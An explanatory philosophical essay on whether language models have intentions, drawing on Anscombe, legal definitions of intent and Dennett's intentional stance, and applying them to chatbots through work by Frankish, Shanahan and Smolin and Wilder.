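# Do language models have intentions? The intentional stance and input-output accounts of intent

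## What intent is and how a language model produces text

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such programs can have intentions, in the everyday sense of aiming at an outcome, as when someone closes a window to keep the rain out. The answer affects other questions, such as whether a language model can lie. The traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, so a program that cannot intend anything cannot lie in that sense, even if it produces false sentences.

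*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) includes a short exchange between a user and GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The user says they think they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replies that the user needs emergency medical help at once, should call their local emergency number and should not try to treat themselves. The exchange is a useful test case for intent because we can ask whether GPT-4 meant to get the user to call.

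A paramedic who gave the same answer over the phone would certainly have an intention in giving it. A pharmacy's recorded phone message telling callers with chest pain to hang up and dial for an ambulance would have no intention of its own, though the people who recorded it would. GPT-4 is like the paramedic because its reply fits the particular question, but it is also like the recording because a company built it to give replies of a certain kind. Researchers often avoid the question of whether such systems have intentions. Ward and colleagues mention one group that studied manipulation and wrote only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. They mention another that left intent out of its definition of lying, saying that nobody had clearly defined intention for language models.

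### Intention and intentionality

Intention is easy to confuse with intentionality, a technical term in the philosophy of mind for the power of a mental state to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists beliefs, hopes, judgments, intentions, love and hatred among the states that have it. An intention also plays a distinctive role in bringing about action. The belief that Paris is in France, by contrast, is about Paris but has no goal. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) even calls the connection between intentionality and ordinary intending "peripheral".

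Most of the confusion comes from the word "intentional", which has two senses. An "intentional action" is one done on purpose. The "intentional stance" is Daniel Dennett's name for the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, and here "intentional" covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Evidence that a language model has internal states about the world therefore would not settle whether it aims at anything.

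### Three uses of the word

The ordinary word "intention" has several uses. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Kieran Setiya illustrates all three with his own writing of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009). He intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, he is typing words intentionally, and he is typing them with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence.

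GPT-4 would have had an intention for the future if it was set on asking, in its next message, whether the ambulance had come. It would have acted intentionally if it wrote its reply on purpose, unlike the way a person sneezes. It would have acted with the intention of getting the user to call if it wrote the reply to bring about that call. The question about the heart attack is about this third sense of intention, which is also the one Ward and colleagues define.

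In an example from Anscombe, a man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. He pumps water and so refills a house's supply, and because the water contains poison, he is poisoning the people who live there. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is refilling the supply, and so on to the poisoning. Each answer gives an intention behind the actions before it. So one stretch of behaviour can have several intentions, including the steps toward a goal.

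English law also treats the steps a person takes to reach a goal as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. If GPT-4 aimed at the user's survival and wrote its reply to bring about a phone call as a means to that goal, then it intended the call too.

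Setiya describes the main task of the philosophy of intention as finding what unites three things: intending to do something later, acting intentionally, and acting with an intention. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has different meanings in the three cases. On the approach that Setiya calls orthodox, intending is a mental state, and philosophers use it to explain both acting intentionally and acting with an intention. Someone who takes this approach may object to picking out one use of the word, on the grounds that nothing can act with an intention unless it can also be in the mental state that people are in when they intend to do something next week. Ward and colleagues treat the senses as distinct, which makes the question easier to handle but does not answer this objection.

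### Desire, foresight and function

People can want something without intending it. They can want sunshine tomorrow, for example, but they cannot intend it, because they have no way to bring it about. They can also aim at something they do not find attractive. Ashton gives the stock example of a patient who books a tooth extraction to avoid toothache later. The patient aims at the extraction, though few patients like the idea of one. Setiya's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it in a thin sense, where the basic sign of wanting is trying to get. Someone can want a thing in this sense and have no appetite for it. So GPT-4's lack of warm feelings about the user's survival is not enough to show that it had no intention.

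Foresight also differs from intention. In law, a person has *direct intent* with respect to a result if they aim to bring it about. They have *oblique intent* with respect to a side effect that they do not aim at but foresee as almost certain. Ashton takes an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Someone places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. Their intent to get the money is direct. They do not aim to kill the passengers, but they know that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, so their intent with respect to the deaths is oblique. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, draws roughly the same distinction with the words "purposely" and "knowingly".

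Likelihood matters more for oblique intent than for direct intent. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still directly intends to hit his target. Oblique intent, which concerns side effects, requires a high likelihood. In murder cases in England and Wales, judges now give juries a direction that dates from the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). As Ashton sets it out, jurors may infer intent from foresight only if they feel sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this. A 1993 Law Commission wording requires only that the side effect would be certain if the main purpose succeeded, so it covers a bomber whose device may well fail to go off.

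In the heart attack exchange, GPT-4 may have directly intended the emergency call. Its reply would probably also frighten the user, but nobody would suppose that GPT-4 was aiming at that. Ward and colleagues aim to capture only direct intent. Ashton thinks oblique intent in algorithms deserves at least as much study, because he expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as a goal.

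Philosophers disagree about whether to call a known side effect intentional. Suppose the man at the pump learns that the water is poisonous and carries on because his employer pays him to pump. Setiya holds that he poisons the household intentionally, even though he does not intend the harm. On Anscombe's account he does not poison them intentionally, because his reply that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job falls outside the range of answers by which she defines intentional action. On both views, he is not pumping in order to poison the household.

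Function is also different from intent. The pharmacy's recorded message is meant to get people in danger to call an ambulance, but that purpose comes from the people who made the recording. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that designers can give an artificial system a function in the same way. A chatbot may well be *for* sending people with chest pain to hospital, but only because its developer wanted it to do so, and this would not show that the chatbot has an aim. The developer's purpose also does not limit whatever aims the chatbot might have, because a program that learns can end up doing things nobody instructed it to do. Much of Ashton's article is about that possibility and who would then be responsible.

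### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given some text, it computes for every token on the list the probability that this token comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from Millière and Buckner, the model is given "To be or not to" and might assign the highest probability to "be". The software then selects one token, often by a random draw weighted toward likelier tokens, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different replies.

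The probabilities come from a neural network, which turns input into output through many layers of simple arithmetic with numerical weights. In *pretraining*, developers gradually adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question about chest pain, it might add more questions, as if continuing a web forum page, instead of answering. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its own responses, so that it favours replies that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

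Developers can also connect a model to tools. When the model's output contains a command in an agreed format, such as a search query, other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model continues from. With the right connection, a model could place the emergency call itself. Its output would still be a string of tokens, but it would affect the world without a person having to act on it.

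### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason, or have other sophisticated capacities, because all it does is predict the next word. Some people make the same inference about intent, arguing that a program that only predicts the next word cannot be trying to get anyone to do anything. According to Millière and Buckner, people who reason this way make two mistakes. They overlook post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction. They also mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may learn to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems, though neither was the objective.

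The man at the pump is moving his arm up and down, and a physiologist could explain every movement by the contraction of his muscles. He could still be poisoning a household, because a true description of the mechanism doesn't rule out other true descriptions of the same behaviour. Similarly, GPT-4 produced its reply token by token, and it may also have been trying to get the user to call.

The argument supports only that "may". A washing machine also has a mechanism, and people do not credit it with aims. Facts about the mechanism can also count against a claim about what a system does. Millière and Buckner point to mathematical proofs of what the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can and cannot compute under various constraints. Someone who thinks that intending requires a kind of processing that these networks cannot do would have a real argument, but they would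 have to name that processing and show that the trained model lacks it. The training objective alone will rarely be enough to show this.

### Where intent might be located

Jurors face a version of this problem with human defendants. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and had to decide from what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. Ashton argues that algorithms differ because people can inspect them, but he adds that some learning algorithms make no explicit prediction of outcomes for an inspector to find. Asking GPT-4 what it meant would not help much. Anscombe asked whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are, and a language model can produce a statement of intent as easily as any other text.

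The jurors used behaviour as evidence of something that they could not see. Some accounts of machine intent make a bolder claim, on which the right pattern of behaviour is all that having an intention amounts to. Whether GPT-4 meant to get the user to call depends in part on where one locates intent:

- In the success of an interpretation: GPT-4 meant to get the user to call if the hypothesis that it was aiming at a call explains its behaviour well, which is the kind of view associated with Dennett.
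- In the dependence of outputs on inputs: GPT-4 meant to get the user to call if its reply would have varied in the right way with its input, for instance if it would have answered differently once a call was certain to happen anyway.
- In internal states with a certain role: GPT-4 meant to get the user to call only if some state inside it had the causes and effects that make a state an intention, such as the role in further reasoning that Michael Bratman assigns to plans.

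## The intentional stance and when it is justified

Dennett's account of belief, desire and intention began with a question about prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or *stances*, for predicting a chess computer's next move. Suppose the computer can take your knight, and you want to know whether it will.

The *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. To predict a chess computer's reply this way, you would trace the electrical effects of your last move through its circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but a chess computer has too many physical variables for anyone to do it in practice. People usually take the physical stance towards a computer only when something has gone wrong, for instance when they predict that it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

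The *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. If you have the program, you can work out the move by following its instructions for the current position. You can describe the parts coarsely, as those that propose moves and those that test their consequences, or finely, as transistors and switches. We make most everyday predictions about machines this way. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

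Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward a chess computer treats it as a player. In Dennett's example, they predict that the computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it does not want that. This prediction requires no knowledge of circuits or code, but it adds the assumption that the program is good enough to find the sensible move. If the program is badly designed, the prediction can fail even when the machine works exactly as designed.

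The same person can take the intentional stance toward a chess computer as its opponent, the design stance as its programmer and the physical stance as its repairman. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move. This rarely narrows the prediction to one move, because perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have some merit. Dennett estimated in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the intentional stance can usually rule out 90 percent of the legal moves.

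### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

In *True Believers* Dennett sets out the intentional strategy as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

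The beliefs a system "ought" to have are those a rational agent in its position would have, with no moral sense intended. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Most people in a room could work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but few have any interest in it, so the rule doesn't attribute a belief about it to most of them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true ones. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever.

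The rule for attributing desires starts from a basic list: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. It then adds whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Under this rule, a chess computer's basic desire is to win, and it wants to keep its rook because rooks help it win.

Dennett also applies the stance to a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. The mouse believes there is a cat to the left and wants to avoid cats and eat cheese, so we predict that it will go right. This prediction depends on assuming that the mouse is rational. Without that assumption, a mouse with these beliefs and desires might still walk up to the cat, and attributing them would predict nothing.

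The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and so believes everything that follows from its beliefs, then lowers this estimate as its behaviour reveals flaws. If there are too many flaws, attributing beliefs and desires to the system no longer yields clear predictions, and the observer has to fall back on the design stance. Dennett therefore expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think that a system is well designed and the other two stances are impractical. The good design can come from engineers or from natural selection. A visitor to a distant planet who knew that its unfamiliar creatures had evolved could work out what they needed and what threatened them, and start predicting their behaviour on that basis.

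### Where intention comes in

Dennett includes intentions among the attitudes that the stance attributes, alongside hopes, fears and hunches, but his procedure has no separate step for attributing them. Still, the last step usually identifies the intention with which a system acts, because predicting the action means finding an outcome that the system wants and an action that it believes will bring that outcome about. If the computer gives up a bishop, and the best interpretation is that it wanted to draw your king into the open, then it gave up the bishop with that intention. The move may also free one of your rooks, a side effect that the computer foresaw but did not intend.

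Attributing an aim can lead to different predictions from attributing a habit. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If training had only tied a stimulus to a set of movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Anyone who takes the intentional stance expects a fifth step. Dennett used the example against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires.

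Dennett's procedure explains less about intentions for the future. A person can want to spend August in Rome and also want to spend it at home, but a sensible person does not intend both, because intending involves having settled the matter. The procedure goes straight from beliefs and desires to an action. An interpreter could add plans wherever they improved the predictions, but Dennett does not say how. This is a gap in the account as a theory of intention, though it matters less for the question of what a system is aiming at in its current actions.

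### What makes an attribution true

Dennett was cautious at first. In 1971 he wrote that his definition of intentional systems did not say that they "really have beliefs and desires", only that people could explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The philosopher Alex Byrne notes in *Interpretivism* that Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) presents his 1981 paper as the flagship expression of his position.

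Robert Nozick objected to the stronger claim. Suppose Martians arrive who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. People are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, so they do not need the intentional stance. It then seems that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are not clever enough to predict behavior without that stance.

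Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what these physically different events have in common, they have missed a pattern, which we describe in terms of what people believe, desire and intend. An observer can choose which stance to adopt, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact.

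This reply depends on what it takes for a pattern to be real. In *Real Patterns* Dennett begins with pictures made of dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, which produces five black bars, and each has some amount of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett calls this the *bit map*. A picture with little noise allows a shorter message, which gives the rule for the bars and then lists the dots that break it. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so a dozen exceptions would add only about 120 bits. In the noisiest picture the exceptions are so numerous that stating the rule saves nothing. On Dennett's test, data contain a real pattern if there is some description for which

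length of the description < length of the bit map

whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

People often accept a few errors in return for a simpler description. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. If both do better than chance, both have found a real pattern, and neither has to be wrong. The intentional stance is like Jones's rule, since its predictions are sometimes wrong but it saves a great deal of work.

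Dennett uses the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how much calculation the intentional stance can save. The simulation runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error. A large enough grid could contain a working computer, made of about ten trillion cells, that plays chess. To predict its next move, an observer could calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or could treat the arrangement as a chess player "trying to achieve checkmate" and work out the likely move in their head. The second method can go wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck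 the machine. Since the rule and the state of every cell can be known, the observer attributes aims to the chess player to save calculation, not to fill a gap in their knowledge of the mechanism.

Dennett calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but the claim that a van's centre of gravity is too high can be true and important. He places himself between philosophers who deny that beliefs are real, such as Paul Churchland, and Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct, but he insisted that it was a separate claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour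 was real. Many small processes might together produce roughly the behaviour of a rational agent without any of them resembling a belief. In support, Dennett quotes Anscombe, who thought that practical reasoning would generally be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, and that its interest lies in describing "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". On this view, a chess computer could intend to win a rook even if nothing inside it corresponds to the words "win the rook".

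Some philosophers find Dennett's account too permissive. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it remains unclear how realist the account is, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test would count against an interpretation that fits only because the interpreter supplied most of the pattern.

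### The argument and its premises

The case for saying that some particular system has intentions then has three premises:

1. The intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour.
2. It does so better than the physical and design stances.
3. Being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, desires and intentions.

If all three premises are true, the system has beliefs, desires and intentions. Which ones it has depends on which interpretation best predicts its behavior. Dennett states the third premise for belief, but he treats desires and intentions as part of the same pattern.

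Reliable predictions alone do not justify the intentional stance, because they are too easy to achieve. Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is accurate but worthless, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The first premise therefore has to mean that the stance gives predictions the observer did not already have. People and good chess programs pass this test easily. The stance sometimes fails for people, for example when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves. Dennett says that there may then be no fact about exactly what the person believes. A stronger realist would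 say that the person has definite beliefs that we cannot discover by taking the stance.

Thermostats are a harder case for the argument. We can reliably predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. If reliable prediction is enough, thermostats have beliefs and desires, which many people would regard as proof that the theory is wrong.

Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he argues that there is very little to them. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something is too much one way or the other. It has a belief about a boiler only because someone has attached it to one. Dennett then imagines improving the device. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people and enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably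 cold, and he has it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition requires a more complicated interior and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, which gives its states more definite content. Dennett concludes that thermostats and people differ only in degree, though the degree is enormous, and that there is no "magic moment" at which a device starts to represent the world.

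Others prefer not to count thermostats as believers at all. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report William Child's distinction between two kinds of interpretationism. *Pure interpretationism* holds that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, while *supplemented interpretationism* adds further conditions. The pure version, they say, might count a thermometer as a believer. They take Dennett to avoid this result through the second premise, which requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. A thermostat fails this requirement because saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees does not improve on the design-stance description "It switches the boiler off at 20 degrees."

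If "better" in this requirement means better for a particular observer, then a chess program would not be a believer for an engineer who understood it completely, and people would not be believers for the Martians. Dennett rejects this, saying that it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. The requirement must therefore be about which description captures what physically different cases have in common, and with what trade-offs. The bit-map test does not settle this, because even a thermostat's behaviour can be described much more briefly than by a full record of it. Dennett's test for real patterns thus admits many systems that the second premise would exclude. In 1981, he treated the thermostat in a way that is closer to the permissive reading. He dismissed the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power there,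 but he kept the thermostat at the bottom of the scale.

The third premise is the most controversial. Someone can accept that the stance predicts a system well, and better than anything else would, but treat this only as good evidence of intentions, as jurors treat a defendant's behaviour. Dennett's main defence is that his standard is less shallow than it sounds, because only something with a rich internal organisation could meet it in any interesting way. This is plausible, but we would expect the same if having intentions depended on the internal organisation and the behaviour were only a sign of it. Byrne says he could not find a clear argument in Dennett's or Davidson's writings for tying the truth about someone's mind to what an interpreter would conclude.

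He also offers a counterexample. You are walking alone through a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You don't react, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You believed at the time that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only your behavior could not tell, because you acted exactly as you would have if you had missed it. The same can happen with an intention that someone forms and drops before acting on it.

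The natural repair is to include what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have mentioned the rabbit. Byrne replies that ordinary observers do not know large numbers of such facts, so an interpreter who did would no longer be an idealised ordinary observer. This is a strong objection to the claim that a skilled enough observer could always discover what someone believes. It has less force against the claim that beliefs and intentions are patterns in what a system does and would do, which Byrne says he is not arguing against. Dennett's reply to the Martians also depends on what would have happened if the broker had placed his order differently. The more modest claim about patterns still faces the objection that the right behaviour could come from the wrong kind of mechanism, such as Ned Block's imagined machine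 that looks up every reply in a table.

### Davidson and Lewis

Donald Davidson also ties the mind to interpretation, but his interpreter differs from Dennett's. Byrne describes Dennett's as an idealised ordinary person who watches someone closely and applies everyday methods without making mistakes. Davidson's is a *radical interpreter*, who arrives like a scientist in a strange land and knows nothing of the language. The interpreter's evidence consists of facts such as a speaker's producing the sounds "es regnet" when it was raining. From this evidence, the interpreter has to work out together what the speaker means and what they believe, since neither is known in advance. An Oxford dissertation, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), uses the radical interpreter to define interpretationism in general as the idea that an account of thought should explain how such an interpreter would ascribe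 thoughts.

Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs and meanings. Byrne finds a problem in Dennett's starting point, the everyday interpreter, that Davidson's avoids. An everyday interpreter has to understand the speaker's language, and assuming that understanding from the outset brings in facts about what the speaker believes. But Byrne doubts that Davidson has shown that his interpreter could always succeed.

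David Lewis used the interpreter for another purpose. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. He is not asking how anyone could find them out. The interpreter is then only a way of presenting the problem, and the relevant facts can include some that no observer could collect. This makes the unmentioned rabbit less of a difficulty, because what the walker would have told the hunter can be one of the facts that determine what he believed.

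## What the intentional stance says about language models

On Dennett's argument, a language model has beliefs, desires and intentions if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably, and better than the other stances do. A single conversation is enough to start checking this. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes an informal experiment in which he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. The chatbot told him that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in 1850, in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and the chatbot said no. He asked where the bride was, and it said Berdychiv. He also asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author got married, and it again said Berdychiv.

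### Two ways to predict one conversation

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward the chatbot attributes to it a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv and a desire to give helpful answers. They can then predict the gist of each reply but not its wording, which is about as much as they could predict for a person. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted the replies without attributing the belief. Using the physical stance is hopeless for a network with billions of parameters, and someone using the design stance can predict only that the reply will be suitable, not its content.

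The obvious alternative to the intentional stance is to treat the chatbot as a producer of likely text. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who asks a language model a question is really asking which words are most likely to follow it, given the statistics of text that people have published. If developers have trained the model further on human ratings, the person is asking for likely words that the raters would approve of.

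The two approaches agree about most of Frankish's transcript, but they come apart elsewhere:

| What the user does | Prediction for a helpful speaker who believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv | Prediction for a producer of likely text |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about Rome, the bride or Sally later in the same conversation | An answer that fits Berdychiv | An answer that fits Berdychiv, because writers usually stay consistent within a conversation |
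| Asks about the wedding again in a new conversation | Berdychiv | Usually Berdychiv, but now and then another plausible place |
| Types the bare question into a model that has had only pretraining | An answer | Perhaps an answer, perhaps more questions, as in a quiz |
| Asks about something that most published text gets wrong | The truth, if the speaker has learned it | The common mistake, unless raters have discouraged it |

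Some evidence supports the right-hand column. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT replied that Balzac married in Paris. On the intentional stance, this error needs a special explanation, but random sampling from likely continuations would occasionally produce it. Shanahan also points out that a bare model will not converse without a suitable prompt. In his example, the software precedes the user's question with a hidden passage that presents what follows as a dialogue with a clever and knowledgeable AI.

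Their agreement in the first row needs qualifying, because an observer who wants to know which text is likely to follow the question about Sally has no table of statistics to consult. The observer instead works out what a well-informed, cooperative writer would say, which means taking the intentional stance toward an imagined writer. Frankish considers treating the model as a system that wants to predict the next word. He says that to get any predictions this way, we would have to attribute to the model very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be no easier than working from the design stance.

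This supports Dennett's second premise, at least for practical purposes. But a sceptic could object that the stance works on people and the model learned from what people wrote, so the stance might work on the model's output even if the model had no aims of its own. Dennett could answer that a system has the pattern if it keeps doing what a rational agent would do in new situations, wherever it learned to do so. Children also learn from other people how to speak and what to want.

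### A test over many questions

One conversation about Balzac is weak evidence of reliability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a much larger test on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about how probable something was and others requiring a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

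Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a single degree of belief about each case, a number *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision they assume that

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Together α and β fix how strong the belief must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and β fixes how sharply the answers switch at that point. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The restriction matters because, without one, a single number could encode any behaviour at all. The hypothesis would then be as empty as the beliefs Dennett invented for his lectern.

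They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even for types of question and settings that were not used to fit the formula.

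The experiment tested beliefs, but some of the prompts also supplied an aim, for example by specifying that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A rational agent with that aim should say yes once the probability passes one in three. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often said yes only at a higher probability when the same problem appeared as a bet. So for the strongest model, a belief together with an instructed aim predicts the decision, as in the last step of Dennett's procedure. Smolin and Wilder did not compare these predictions with predictions based on what text was likely. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

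### Shorthand for something else

People say that their phone thinks they are in the car park, or that the mail server won't talk to the network. Shanahan regards such remarks as a harmless use of the intentional stance, since nobody goes on to treat the phone or the server as a person. He doesn't object to people talking about language models in the same way, provided they remember that it is shorthand. He worries that they will forget, because language models behave much more like people than mail servers do.

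Shanahan compares two conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably say that both of them knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect what she believes. He has some idea of what she wants to know and intends to tell her. If she doubted him, he could look the answer up, ask someone or argue the point. According to Shanahan, a simple system like BOT can do none of this and has no communicative intent, and even under the intentional stance it does not know that a person is asking.

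Shanahan separates the bare language model from the system built around it. He thinks attributing knowledge of geography to the bare model is a category mistake. A model may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, but this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. It may also "know" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the completed phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. He thinks the whole system could in principle have beliefs, but that his example system, BOT, lacks them because it cannot correct what it says in light of evidence from the world. He finds the intentional stance more compelling for a system that regularly consults outside sources and updates itself.

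Shanahan's argument is more convincing for BOT than for later systems. A program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again corrects its output against something outside itself. The intentional stance also probably gives some licence for attributing awareness of a user. Frankish asked for short answers and got them, and "it knows that he wants short answers" predicts this well. Shanahan's deeper disagreement is with Dennett's third premise, because Shanahan thinks "as if" falls short of the real thing. He asks whether we would still want to use the word "belief" once we knew more about how the system works, and he thinks we would not for simple chatbots. He does not offer a rival theory of belief.

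### One aim or many

Frankish accepts Dennett's test, and on that basis he attributes millions of beliefs to language models. He finds desires much harder to attribute. When people speak, they usually want to perform an act, such as warning someone, and to have some further effect, such as making that person careful. To work out whether a language model could have such desires, Frankish uses Dennett's rule that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to communicate because they cannot survive without cooperating. A language model has no needs that informing or comforting anyone would meet, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute a desire to do either. The stance then seems to fail, because it treats the model as a speaker but finds no desire that would explain why it speaks.

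Frankish resolves the problem by returning to the chess computer. The simplest motive to attribute to it is a desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. He proposes that a language model likewise wants to play what he calls the *chat game*, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation: informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. In his view, all of a model's other desires serve this one. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but only one goal.

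On this account, GPT-4 told the user with chest pain to call an ambulance because that was a good move in the game. It was not trying to get the user to call, or even giving advice.

The argument has two weak points. The first is the appeal to needs. Dennett's procedure also takes a system's purpose into account, which is how a chess computer comes to want to win. In the same way, a chatbot built to advise people could acquire a desire to advise them. Frankish could reply that this extra desire predicts nothing new, because a good player of the chat game would say exactly what a sincere adviser would say. But elsewhere he treats interpretations that predict equally well as different ways of stating the same facts, as when he considers whether the chatbot has beliefs about Balzac or only about sentences that mention Balzac. If he treated aims the same way, "it wants to inform the user" and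 "it wants to make the move that an informative person would make" would be two descriptions of the same pattern.

The other weak point is that the argument applies only to systems that just produce text. Frankish says that if people only talked, it might be just as good to interpret them as playing the chat game too. We attribute more to people because their talk is part of a larger pattern of behaviour. Many language models now edit files and operate other software. To predict what such a system will do after a program fails its test, an interpreter has to attribute to it the aim of getting the program to work. Frankish could count this aim as a means to playing the game well. But an agent intends its means too, so a system with a single ultimate desire could still have many intentions.

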